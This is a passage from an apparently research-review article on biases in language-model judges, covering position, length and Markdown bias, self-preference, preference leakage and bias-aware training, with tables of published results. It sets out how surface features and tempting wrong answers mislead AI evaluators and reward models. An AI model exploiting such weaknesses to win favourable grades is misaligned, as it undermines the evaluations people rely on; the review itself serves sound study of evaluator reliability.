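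Tests by Lukassen and colleagues showed that answer order affects GPT-4o's judgments. Its results show how large the effects of format and length can be in a widely used judge, but they provide little evidence about judges that pass the swap test. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, though Google's guidance on auditing judges still lists a preference for longer answers and undue weight on formatting alongside sensitivity to order, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

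### Length correlations close to zero

The main contrary evidence comes from Norman and colleagues. They showed 21 judges the pairs in MT-Bench in both orders and measured how each judge's verdicts correlated with the difference in length between the answers. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and all but three were below 0.005. Position bias varied far more, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. (This measure is the distance between the first place's share of wins and one half.)

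Their panel is also newer than the one in JudgeBiasBench, and its best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, changed their verdicts on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the strongest judges of early 2026 had largely overcome both biases. Norman and colleagues recommend that people who validate judges pay less attention to length under standard pairwise instructions. They add that they used a single set of instructions, measured the effect of length only on MT-Bench, and disabled or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer.

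A correlation does not measure the same thing as an edit. Suppose a judge's preference for one answer over another is *aq* + *bl*, where *q* is the difference in quality and *l* the difference in length. Put *q* and *l* on scales with the same spread, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. The covariance of the judge's preference with length is then

*aρ* + *b*

An edit that changes only length measures *b*, the weight the judge gives to length, while a correlational test measures the whole sum. If longer answers in the data tend to be worse, with *ρ* = −0.3, the scores of a judge with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3 show no correlation with length, even though the judge rewards it. If longer answers tend to be better, a correlation of zero means that *b* is negative and the judge penalises length.

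The human votes in the data therefore matter. In *AlpacaEval*, people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. Suppose people did the same on 100 MT-Bench pairs, and a judge with no lean towards length chose the longer answer in 50 of them. The strongest judges in this study agree with people on about 84% of pairs, which leaves 16 disagreements. To choose the longer answer only 50 times, the judge would have to pick the shorter one in 15 of those 16. That would be a marked preference for brevity compared with people, and it would have to appear in judges from nine different companies.

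More likely, people voting on MT-Bench favour length less than this, or the correlation misses something. Chen and colleagues could predict most MT-Bench votes from surface properties such as length, so the votes are probably related to length. The corresponding correlation for the human votes would help to decide between these explanations, but Norman and colleagues do not give it.

The correlations are also smaller than one would expect from chance. In a sample of 2,391 comparisons, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. Here all 21 values are below 0.011. This pattern is still odd even though the 21 results are not independent, since the judges saw the same pairs and often agreed.

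The way the calculation combines the two orders might explain it. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer comes first. The judge replies A, and the first answer is longer by some amount *L*. After the swap, it replies B, and the first answer is shorter by *L*. If the calculation updates the length difference after the swap, both orders show the same preference for length and the correlation is strong. If it keeps the original difference of +*L*, the replies A and B cancel, and even this judge gets a correlation of zero. Norman and colleagues' definition does not specify how the two orders enter the calculation, so this is only a possibility. Running this always-longer rule through the same code would show which difference the calculation uses.

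### The same models in a controlled test

Soumik tested five of the same models with controlled edits, so the two methods can be compared directly. The test includes 50 pairs in which one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another set, both answers have the same content, but one is in plain prose and the other uses Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. Soumik intended each of these pairs to be a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to +1.

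| Judge | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Length score (Soumik) | Markdown score (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |

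Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias of all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but it has the strongest preference for Markdown of the five here. The Markdown scores are averages over both orders, so judging every pair in both orders would not remove the preference. The length correlations do not predict the results of the controlled test. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has one of the lowest correlations of the five but the highest length score.

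To find out whether Markdown simply makes answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. On average, they preferred the Markdown version in 57% of them. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The human sample is small, but a gap of up to 40 percentage points between the judges and the people is hard to attribute to readability alone.

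The evidence on length is weaker. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a score can reach 0.28, so only the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B are clearly different from zero. Also, a tie is the right verdict only if the expansion added nothing useful. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer short, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Soumik takes this as a sign that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o respond to quality, since they reward completeness but not padding. The result is less informative for the other three, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get all of these pairs right.

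The low scores for GPT-4o seem to conflict with the HUB-J results, in which it reversed more than a third of its verdicts after changes in format or length. This may be partly because reformatting a text as Markdown is a smaller change than reorganising it into a comprehensive list. In addition, a reversal rate counts every changed verdict, while opposite preferences cancel out in Soumik's score.

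All five models scored 0.04 or less on Soumik's own test of position bias. That test is less demanding than the one in the table because it uses two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise and call a tie. On real pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125.

### Consistent judges with a firm stereotype

A judge can also be consistent because it strongly prefers one answer for a poor reason. Kassis (2026) reports a small example in *MIMEO*. MIMEO is a tool that collects an expert's public work and turns it into a file of instructions for an AI agent. Kassis asked four judges which of two answers sounded more like a particular expert, such as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. One answer came from an agent given the MIMEO file, and the other from an agent given either a one-line instruction to imitate the expert or a profile that a model had written from memory.

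The judges saw 112 pairs in both orders. Claude Opus 5 gave the sourced answers only 37% of the vote and Grok 4.6 gave them 41%, while GPT-5.6 Terra Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear preference. Kassis suggests that a judge compares each answer with its own idea of the expert, so an answer based on a similar stereotype seems more faithful than one with unfamiliar details from the record.

The two judges that preferred the stereotype were also the most consistent when the answers were swapped. On engineering tasks, they gave the same verdict in both orders on 58% and 72% of pairs, compared with 42% and 54% for the other two judges. On short, open questions, they did so on 88% and 93% of pairs, compared with 71% and 79%.

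Kassis calls this pattern exploratory. With four judges, any given pair would be the two most consistent about one time in six by chance. The pattern did not appear when the same judges compared the quality of the advice. GPT-5.6 Terra Pro was then the most consistent on the engineering tasks and tied with Claude Opus 5 on the open questions. Judges also differ in how often they declare ties, which affects how often their verdicts match by chance. There is no answer key for which text really sounds like Karpathy, so the stereotype is a hypothesis about why the judges differed.

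The pattern is still what we would expect from the split between content and position. A firm stereotype would enlarge the content part, *d*, which would keep a judge's verdicts stable when the answers swap places and move its votes away from an even split.

### One judge before and after training

None of these studies tests the same judge before and after swap training. Auto-J and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ in their underlying model, size, age and training data, and any of these could explain why one is so much more sensitive to length. JudgeBiasBench does not include the models that JudgeLM and Auto-J started from, so it cannot separate the effects of their training from biases the original models already had.

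The nearest comparison is a baseline that Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained for another purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small set of written judgments, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The training included no deliberately biased answers and no reward for giving the same verdict in both orders. On the general benchmarks, they counted a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders.

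| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, right in both orders | 68.3% | 80.4% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 37.1% | 53.4% |
| JudgeBiasBench, accuracy before edits | 71.8% | 73.1% |
| JudgeBiasBench, accuracy after edits | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| JudgeBiasBench, bias sensitivity rate | 26.9% | 20.7% |

The judge became much better at choosing the right answer in both orders, and its overall sensitivity to the edits fell by 6.2 points. A smaller position bias cannot explain all of that fall. The position test makes up 500 of the benchmark's 4,504 pairs, and the untrained model lost 30% of its right verdicts there. Removing that loss would lower overall sensitivity by only 3.3 points, so at least 2.9 points must come from other tests.

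This result is mildly encouraging for training that rewards correct verdicts. It is weaker evidence about a method such as PA-GRPO, which also rewards a judge for choosing the same wrong answer twice. Zhou, Huang and colleagues give only the overall rate for the trained version, so its preference for longer answers could have shrunk, stayed the same or grown while other biases weakened.

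## Does a judge that ignores order still favour its own answers?

A model sometimes judges its own answers, for instance on a leaderboard that ranks the judge too. An order swap cannot show whether it favours its own answers. If a judge always picks the answer it wrote, it picks the same text in both orders and passes every swap. Like a preference for length, a preference for its own answers belongs to the content part, *d*.

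In tests that control for answer quality, some judges favour their own answers and others mark them down. Much of the apparent favouritism in early studies had other causes.

### When a high win rate is deserved

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. A model that writes good answers should choose them often, so its raw win rate is not evidence of bias. Suppose four judges each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's, and none changes its verdict after a swap:

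| Judge | Own answer is better | Own answer chosen when better | Own answer chosen when worse | Raw win rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 78 | 2 | 80% | 0 |
| Q | 50 | 48 | 17 | 65% | +15 |
| R | 30 | 28 | 17 | 45% | +15 |
| S | 30 | 15 | 35 | 50% | +20 |

The excess is the raw win rate minus the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Judge P has the highest win rate but no excess. Judge R rejects its own answers in most pairs, but it still picks them more often than they are better.

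Judge S has the largest excess but no self-preference at all. It picks one answer at random and repeats that choice after the swap. Because its own answers are usually worse, choosing them half the time is too often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two kinds of error behind the excess. Let *w* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, *v* the share of those in which it chooses that answer, and *u* the share of the remaining pairs in which it chooses its own, worse answer. Then

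excess = (1 − *w*) × *u* − *w* × (1 − *v*)

The left-hand term is the undeserved credit the judge gives its own answers, and the right-hand term is the credit they deserve but don't get. Studies of harmful self-preference focus on *u*, which is 24% for judge R and 50% for judge S.

### Finding a standard of quality

A program can check which answer is right for maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that, on such tasks, strong judges mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were correct, according to the research review in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026).

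Open-ended answers need outside raters, either people or other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three models as "gold" judges and measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers differ from theirs. In *UDA* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had ten models judge one another's answers to the same 500 prompts. GLM-4-Flash gave its own answers a win rate of 34%, while the other judges gave them 18% on average. GPT-4o rated its own answers lower than the others did, at 26% against 42%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models on such a panel can share a bias.

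A third approach is to compare only answers of about equal quality, so that a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own.

### Twenty judges and equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took this third approach in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 questions from *AlpacaEval*. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers counted two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by soaking it in a bag of vinegar.

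Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, Yang, Hu and colleagues took pairs written by other models, chose one answer in each pair as the target, and measured how often the judge picked the target both times. Self-preference is the rate at which a model picked its own answer minus this baseline rate. The last column below shows how often the judge recognised the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5.

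| Judge | Own answer chosen twice | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Right on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
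| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Recognising quality well did not make a judge neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat did best on the clear cases and favoured its own answers most strongly. Among the 13 judges that got at least 80% of the clear cases right, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four disfavoured them by more than 8.

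Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that greater capability often goes with more self-preference. Some comparisons fit this conclusion, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 with the older DeepSeek-V3-0324. But across all 20 judges, the correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. The figures are better evidence that capability doesn't eliminate self-preference than that capability increases it.

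The measure also fails to capture the preferences of judges that change their pick when the answers are swapped. Llama-3.2-3B almost never picked the same answer twice, so its score of −0.1 doesn't show whether it is neutral. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, both strong reasoning models, were right on only 55% and 51% of the clear cases. The prompt asked for a single letter, which may not have suited them.

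It is also uncertain how equal in quality the paired answers were. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the limit for a match. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable, since Yang, Hu and colleagues chose hard cases for the check.

More seriously, the baseline doesn't remove a general preference for a style, though they say it does. Suppose a judge favours bulleted lists and its own answers contain more of them than most. It will choose its own answers more often than an arbitrary target, even if it favours another model's lists just as much. To rule this out, we need to know how other judges assess the same answers.

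### A shared taste for model-written text

Żatuchin made this comparison with data from Laurito and colleagues (2025), who had five models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of a product, research paper or film. The same five models wrote the model descriptions, so each model judged its own text and the other four models' texts.

The analysis treats the share of wins for writer *i*'s text with judge *j* as a sum:

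share = average + appeal of *i*'s text + *j*'s liking for model-written text + *γ* if *i* and *j* are the same model

*γ* is the own-model premium, the extra support a text receives from the model that wrote it. It averaged 1.9 percentage points across the three kinds of description (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large effect is unlikely.

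The shared preference was far larger. All five judges preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If Żatuchin had looked only at GPT-4's verdicts on its own text, the result would have looked like strong self-preference.

The result covers only five models, none released after 2024, and the premium for film summaries, 5.4 points, narrowly missed statistical significance. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested newer judges on medical questions and compared how each judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked the same answer. Unlike in the earlier result, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even after corrections for position and for generosity in scoring. The results may differ because the product descriptions all drew on the same facts,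 whereas medical answers can contradict each other, and a judge is likely to favour an answer that matches its own medical opinion, whoever wrote it.

### Preferring a wrong answer, whoever wrote it

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own mistakes or have trouble recognising mistakes in general. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly, or less well than a rival, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. A judge that is merely unsure, like judge S, should vote for the replacement about as often as for its own answer.

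They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The average conceals large differences, because some judges preferred the other model's wrong answers and so lost more than 100%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a clear preference remained for most judges, and it grew with the size of the Qwen2.5 models:

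| Judge | Questions | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | +10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0% | +12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6% | +17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 points |

This is better evidence that capability can increase self-preference than the study of 20 judges. However, none of the four Llama judges showed an excess on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A large model's wrong answers may also be more persuasive than the smaller models' wrong answers that replaced them. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only models of similar accuracy, and separately by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer. Both checks supported the main result, though less precisely.

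### Why a judge might favour its own text

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They asked models to pick out their own news summaries and, separately, to judge which summaries were better. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more, and training a model to recognise its own text strengthened the preference.

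Recognition and preference could also be linked because models claim the text they think is better. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which models relied mostly on quality to decide which answers were theirs. A model that does this will tend to claim the answers it prefers, even if it can't recognise its own writing. The evidence that models prefer their own text has also weakened. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own.

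Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggested a simpler mechanism, which doesn't require the judge to recognise its own writing. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and a text made of probable words has low perplexity. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generates text using those same probabilities. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever had written it.

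Shared training data could spread such a preference to other models. Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model wrote. If the stronger model later acts as judge, it may reward the style it passed on, an effect called preference leakage. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes three ways the judge and the model that supplied the data may be related: they may be the same model, they may belong to the same family, or one may descend from the other. Żatuchin's review includes two studies of family preference. Awuni and colleagues (2026) never let a judge score its own answers, and still found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for answers from its family. Philipp and colleagues (2026) compared judges with physicians and found advantages of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Gemma.

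Related models may also make the same mistakes. One commenter on a summary of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's work pointed out that a judge must answer a question itself before it can mark someone else's answer. Two copies of a model tend to reach the same conclusion, so each is likely to mark the other correct. The Decoder describes supporting research in which judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own.

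### Changing the author without changing the answer

Testers can separate these mechanisms by changing the wording, the apparent author or the real author. The table shows how each change should affect a judge's preference for its own answer if only one mechanism caused that preference.

| Change | Recognition | Predictable text | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords the answer | Falls | Falls | Stays |
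| The prompt names a false author | May follow the label | Stays | Stays |
| Another model's answer with the same mistake replaces it | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| Another model's answer, equally predictable to the judge, replaces it | Falls | Stays | Falls, unless the mistake is the same |

Rewording can affect quality, so it needs the same checks as any other edit. The tester should also reword the rival answer with the same model, or only one of the two will take on that model's style. *Beyond the Surface* reports such a test, and according to Żatuchin, giving both answers a common style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Wording therefore explains a substantial part of the effect, but this test cannot show whether the judge recognises its own wording or favours wording it finds predictable.

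False labels test a judge's response to claimed authorship, because the text stays the same. Real model names complicate the test. When Saraf and colleagues (2025) attached them to blog posts, the name Claude raised all three judges' scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude's apparent bias towards itself and Gemini's apparent bias against itself may both have been responses to reputation.

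Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then rated one another's selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

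Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

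Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually made it. Adding the labels led six of the ten judges both to raise scores for their "own" selections and to lower them for others. In a second test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

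Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the predictability explanation, since a judge should have found its own selections familiar. The test is weak on that point because none of the judges had written the sentences in the selections. The label effect also cannot explain self-preference when judges see no labels, as is usual. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the models' names made self-preference about 8% smaller, so hiding them would not have removed the bias.

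### Judges with different characters

Companies now train a model's character, meaning its dispositions and values, which could give related judges the same blind spots. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when that model came from their own family.

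Character can therefore change a judge's standards without making it favour its own kind. A strict judge gives every story low marks. This matters when comparing scores from different judges, but strictness alone does not change which story wins. Garg's results concern fiction and might not apply to questions where models of the same family share a mistaken belief.

### What swap training does to the measurement

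No published study appears to have measured self-preference in the same judge before and after swap training. Soumik tested five judges that showed almost no position bias on identical answers, and found that their preferences between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently favour the judge's own model family. Those judges were general-purpose models, so the result doesn't show how swap training would affect self-preference.

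Position bias can distort measurements of self-preference. In Żatuchin's data, order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on its own product descriptions but only 26% of its verdicts on the others. This made the model appear to disfavour its own text by 19.5 points, but on the pairs where it chose the same description in both orders, it favoured its own by 1.9 points.

Removing position bias can therefore make self-preference look stronger when nothing else has changed. Suppose a judge going by content favours its own answer on 70% of equally good pairs, but position overrides content on half of all pairs. On the measure that Yang, Hu and colleagues use, the judge picks its own answer in both orders on 35% of pairs and an arbitrary target in both orders on 25%, so its self-preference is 10 points. After training removes the position bias, the rates are 70% and 50%, and self-preference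 is 20 points. Among only the pairs with stable verdicts, the judge picks its own answer 70% of the time both before and after training.

A judge can also pick up a preference from its training labels. *JudgeLM* was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, with a swapped copy of each pair. If GPT-4 favoured answers that resembled its own, the swapped copies trained the smaller model to favour them in both orders, even though it had not written them.

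## Does training on more kinds of change remove bias?

Training on order swaps can remove only the position part of a verdict. A developer who also wants the judge to ignore length, formatting and claimed popularity can train it on changes to those features too. Each surface feature adds a term to the content part, *d*, and successful training on a feature brings its term to zero. If training covered every surface feature, only quality would be left in *d*. But nobody has a complete list, which is why Lai and colleagues search for new features automatically.

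Training a judge against many biases could still reduce biases left out of training if the judge learned something general, such as checking an answer for errors before reacting to its style. To find out, a tester has to try a kind of change that the judge wasn't trained on. On the kinds it was trained on, a judge that has learned to assess quality looks the same as one that has learned a separate rule for each bias.

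### Wrong answers written to tempt the judge

Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges on the same 12 biases that their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, tests. They started with ordinary pairs from a general preference dataset. For the nine biases that concern an answer's wording, GPT-4o left the right answer unchanged and wrote additional wrong answers, each with a subtle error and the tempting feature. For the question about ice, such an answer might cite an impressive handbook as proof that cold things rise. For the other three biases (majority opinion, apparent second thoughts and position), the team changed the prompt or the order. GPT-4o then checked the results, and the team discarded the 11.9% in which the right answer was no longer better.

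The pairwise judges were trained in two stages. Each judge first imitated GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. It then trained with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for naming the better answer and 0 for naming the worse one, with 0.5 deducted for a badly formatted reply. The training data had one biased pair for every four ordinary pairs.

Scorers learned from a contrastive loss, which compares the right answer with all the wrong answers to the same question at once. If *s*⁺ is the score of the right answer and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the scores of the wrong ones, the loss is

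−ln [ exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) + exp(*s*₁/*τ*) + exp(*s*₂/*τ*) + …) ]

with *τ* = 0.5. Suppose the right answer scores 2, an ordinary wrong answer 0 and a tempting wrong answer 1.5. The three exponentials are about 54.6, 1 and 20.1, so the loss is 0.33. Without the tempting answer it would be only 0.02. Training lowers each wrong answer's score in proportion to its exponential, so here it pushes the tempting answer down 20 times as hard as the ordinary one.

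The table shows the results for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. For the pairwise judge, "ordinary training" means the same two stages without the biased examples. For the scorer, it means training with a simpler loss that compares one right answer with one wrong answer.

| Judge | Accuracy before edits | Accuracy after edits | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
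| Pairwise, ordinary training | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Pairwise, OffsetBias | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 51.4% |
| Pairwise, bias-aware training | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Scorer, ordinary training | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Scorer, OffsetBias | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 61.4% |
| Scorer, bias-aware training | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |

Compared with ordinary training, bias-aware training roughly halved the pairwise judge's sensitivity and cut the scorer's by almost two thirds. Most of the scorer's improvement came from the biased examples rather than the contrastive loss. Adding the examples while keeping the simpler loss lowered its sensitivity from 33.3% to 14.4%, whereas changing only the loss lowered it to 30.4%.

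After training on biased examples, the pairwise judge's agreement with JudgeBench was 3.7 points lower than after ordinary training. That is about 13 of the 350 pairs, so it could be chance, but the judge also did slightly worse on three other general benchmarks. Adding more biased examples made its performance worse. When there were as many biased examples as ordinary pairs, the bias sensitivity rate was 11.9%, no better than with one in five, and agreement on RMB, one of those general benchmarks, had fallen from 61.6% to 53.2%. Training on biased examples does not always reduce agreement, since the scorer trained on them with the simpler loss reached 63.1% on JudgeBench, up from 60.9%.

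### Training and testing on the same list

The training and test examples came from different datasets, and different models wrote the tempting answers, so the results show that what the judges learned carried over to new questions and to another model's style of rewriting. But both sets covered the same 12 biases, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues do not report a test on a bias left out of training. They could have trained on 11 biases and tested on the twelfth, repeating this for each bias.

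The closest substitute is a comparison with OffsetBias, an earlier training set of wrong answers that look good on the surface but contain serious errors. OffsetBias covers general kinds of error and was not designed around the 12 biases, although some of its examples probably display a few of them. With the same simple loss, adding OffsetBias lowered the scorer's rate by 3.7 points, while adding examples of the 12 biases lowered it by 18.9. The two sets may also differ in size and quality, but the gap suggests that most of the benefit came from training on the biases in the test, not from learning a general ability to look past appearances.

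Results on general benchmarks support the same conclusion. A judge that had become better at finding errors in attractive answers should also do better on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively wrong. Neither of the bias-aware judges in the table did better there than its ordinary counterpart.

### Learning to distrust a feature

Bias-aware training can also overcorrect. GPT-4o added the tempting features only to wrong answers, so a judge could learn that a citation or a confident tone signals an error. This rule would raise the judge's score on JudgeBiasBench, because the benchmark's wording edits also add features such as length, authority and tone to the worse answer and weaken them in the better one.

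The table of results contains a possible sign of such distrust. Edits designed to mislead the pairwise judge raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%. The bias sensitivity rate does not show this, but we can recover the changes in both directions from the published accuracies and rates:

| Pairwise judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 886 | 416 |
| Ordinary training | about 680 | about 310 |
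| Bias-aware training | about 350 | about 590 |

Before training, the edits shifted the judge's verdicts towards the worse answer. After bias-aware training, they shifted them towards the better one, and the imbalance between the two directions was far too large to be chance. A judge that ignored the features would have changed its verdict about equally often in each direction, unless the edited pairs were easier to judge.

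The edited pairs may have been easier, because for most of the biases the benchmark includes only those that Gemini-2.5-Pro judged correctly. Adding each feature to the better answer instead would show which explanation is correct, since a judge that penalizes the feature would then become less accurate.

Overcorrection of this kind occurs in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on maths questions, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer in two versions, of about 171 and 477 words. An unbiased model should prefer the right answer equally often in both versions. An older model preferred it much more often when it was long. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was long, so they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to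 eliminate the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

The newer scorers in that test include the two Skywork V2 models that lost the fewest verdicts to length edits in JudgeBiasBench. A scorer that disliked length would have looked robust to those edits.

### A detector that learned the wrong rule

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues left the judge unchanged and trained a second model, a bias detector, to read each verdict and decide whether a bias had caused it. If the detector finds a bias, the judge reconsiders its verdict. The researchers trained the detector on four biases together: length, position, majority opinion and emotional tone.

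The length examples paired a right answer, cut down to its final result of about 2 tokens, with a wrong answer of about 139. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels did well on similar test examples, but its accuracy fell to zero on a new set in which the longer answer was always right. It had learned to treat choosing the longer answer as a mistake. A detector that also learned from written explanations of why each verdict was or wasn't biased stayed accurate on the new set.

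The explanations helped the detector use the four biases more sensibly, but it is less clear how far its skill extends. An 8-billion-parameter version raised the accuracy of eight judges by 37 percentage points on the original length test. The gains on length bias in two outside benchmarks were 1.0 points for LLMBar and 2.1 for JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on those benchmarks by 11.1 and 6.8 points. Yang, Bao and colleagues also found that the detector worked on factual questions after learning about length bias only from maths questions, and on examples that combined two of its biases. All of these tests used biases the detector had been trained on.

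### Training on one bias and testing on others

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested a language model on biases held out of its training. They first had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions normally and saved its reasoning. They then added a hint from the user that a particular option was correct, and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway. This training doesn't use labels for the correct answers, so, like training on unlabelled order swaps, it teaches only consistency.

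The hint pointed to a random option, so it was sometimes right. Training therefore encouraged the model to ignore hints rather than reject the hinted option. The tempting answers in JudgeBiasBench's training data are not balanced in this way.

The table gives the rate of biased answers on new questions. For the hints and most other biases, the rate is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt pushed it toward that option. For answer order, the model judged which of two answers was better, and the rate is the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. The control model trained for just as long on its own unbiased answers.

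| Bias | Before training | Control | Trained to ignore hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's hint (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Mislabelled worked example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Irrelevant fact | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Across the eight held-out biases, the average rate fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. Consistency training on one bias can therefore reduce biases it did not include. The held-out rate fell by 37% when training used many versions of the hint for that one bias, but by only 20% when it used a single version.

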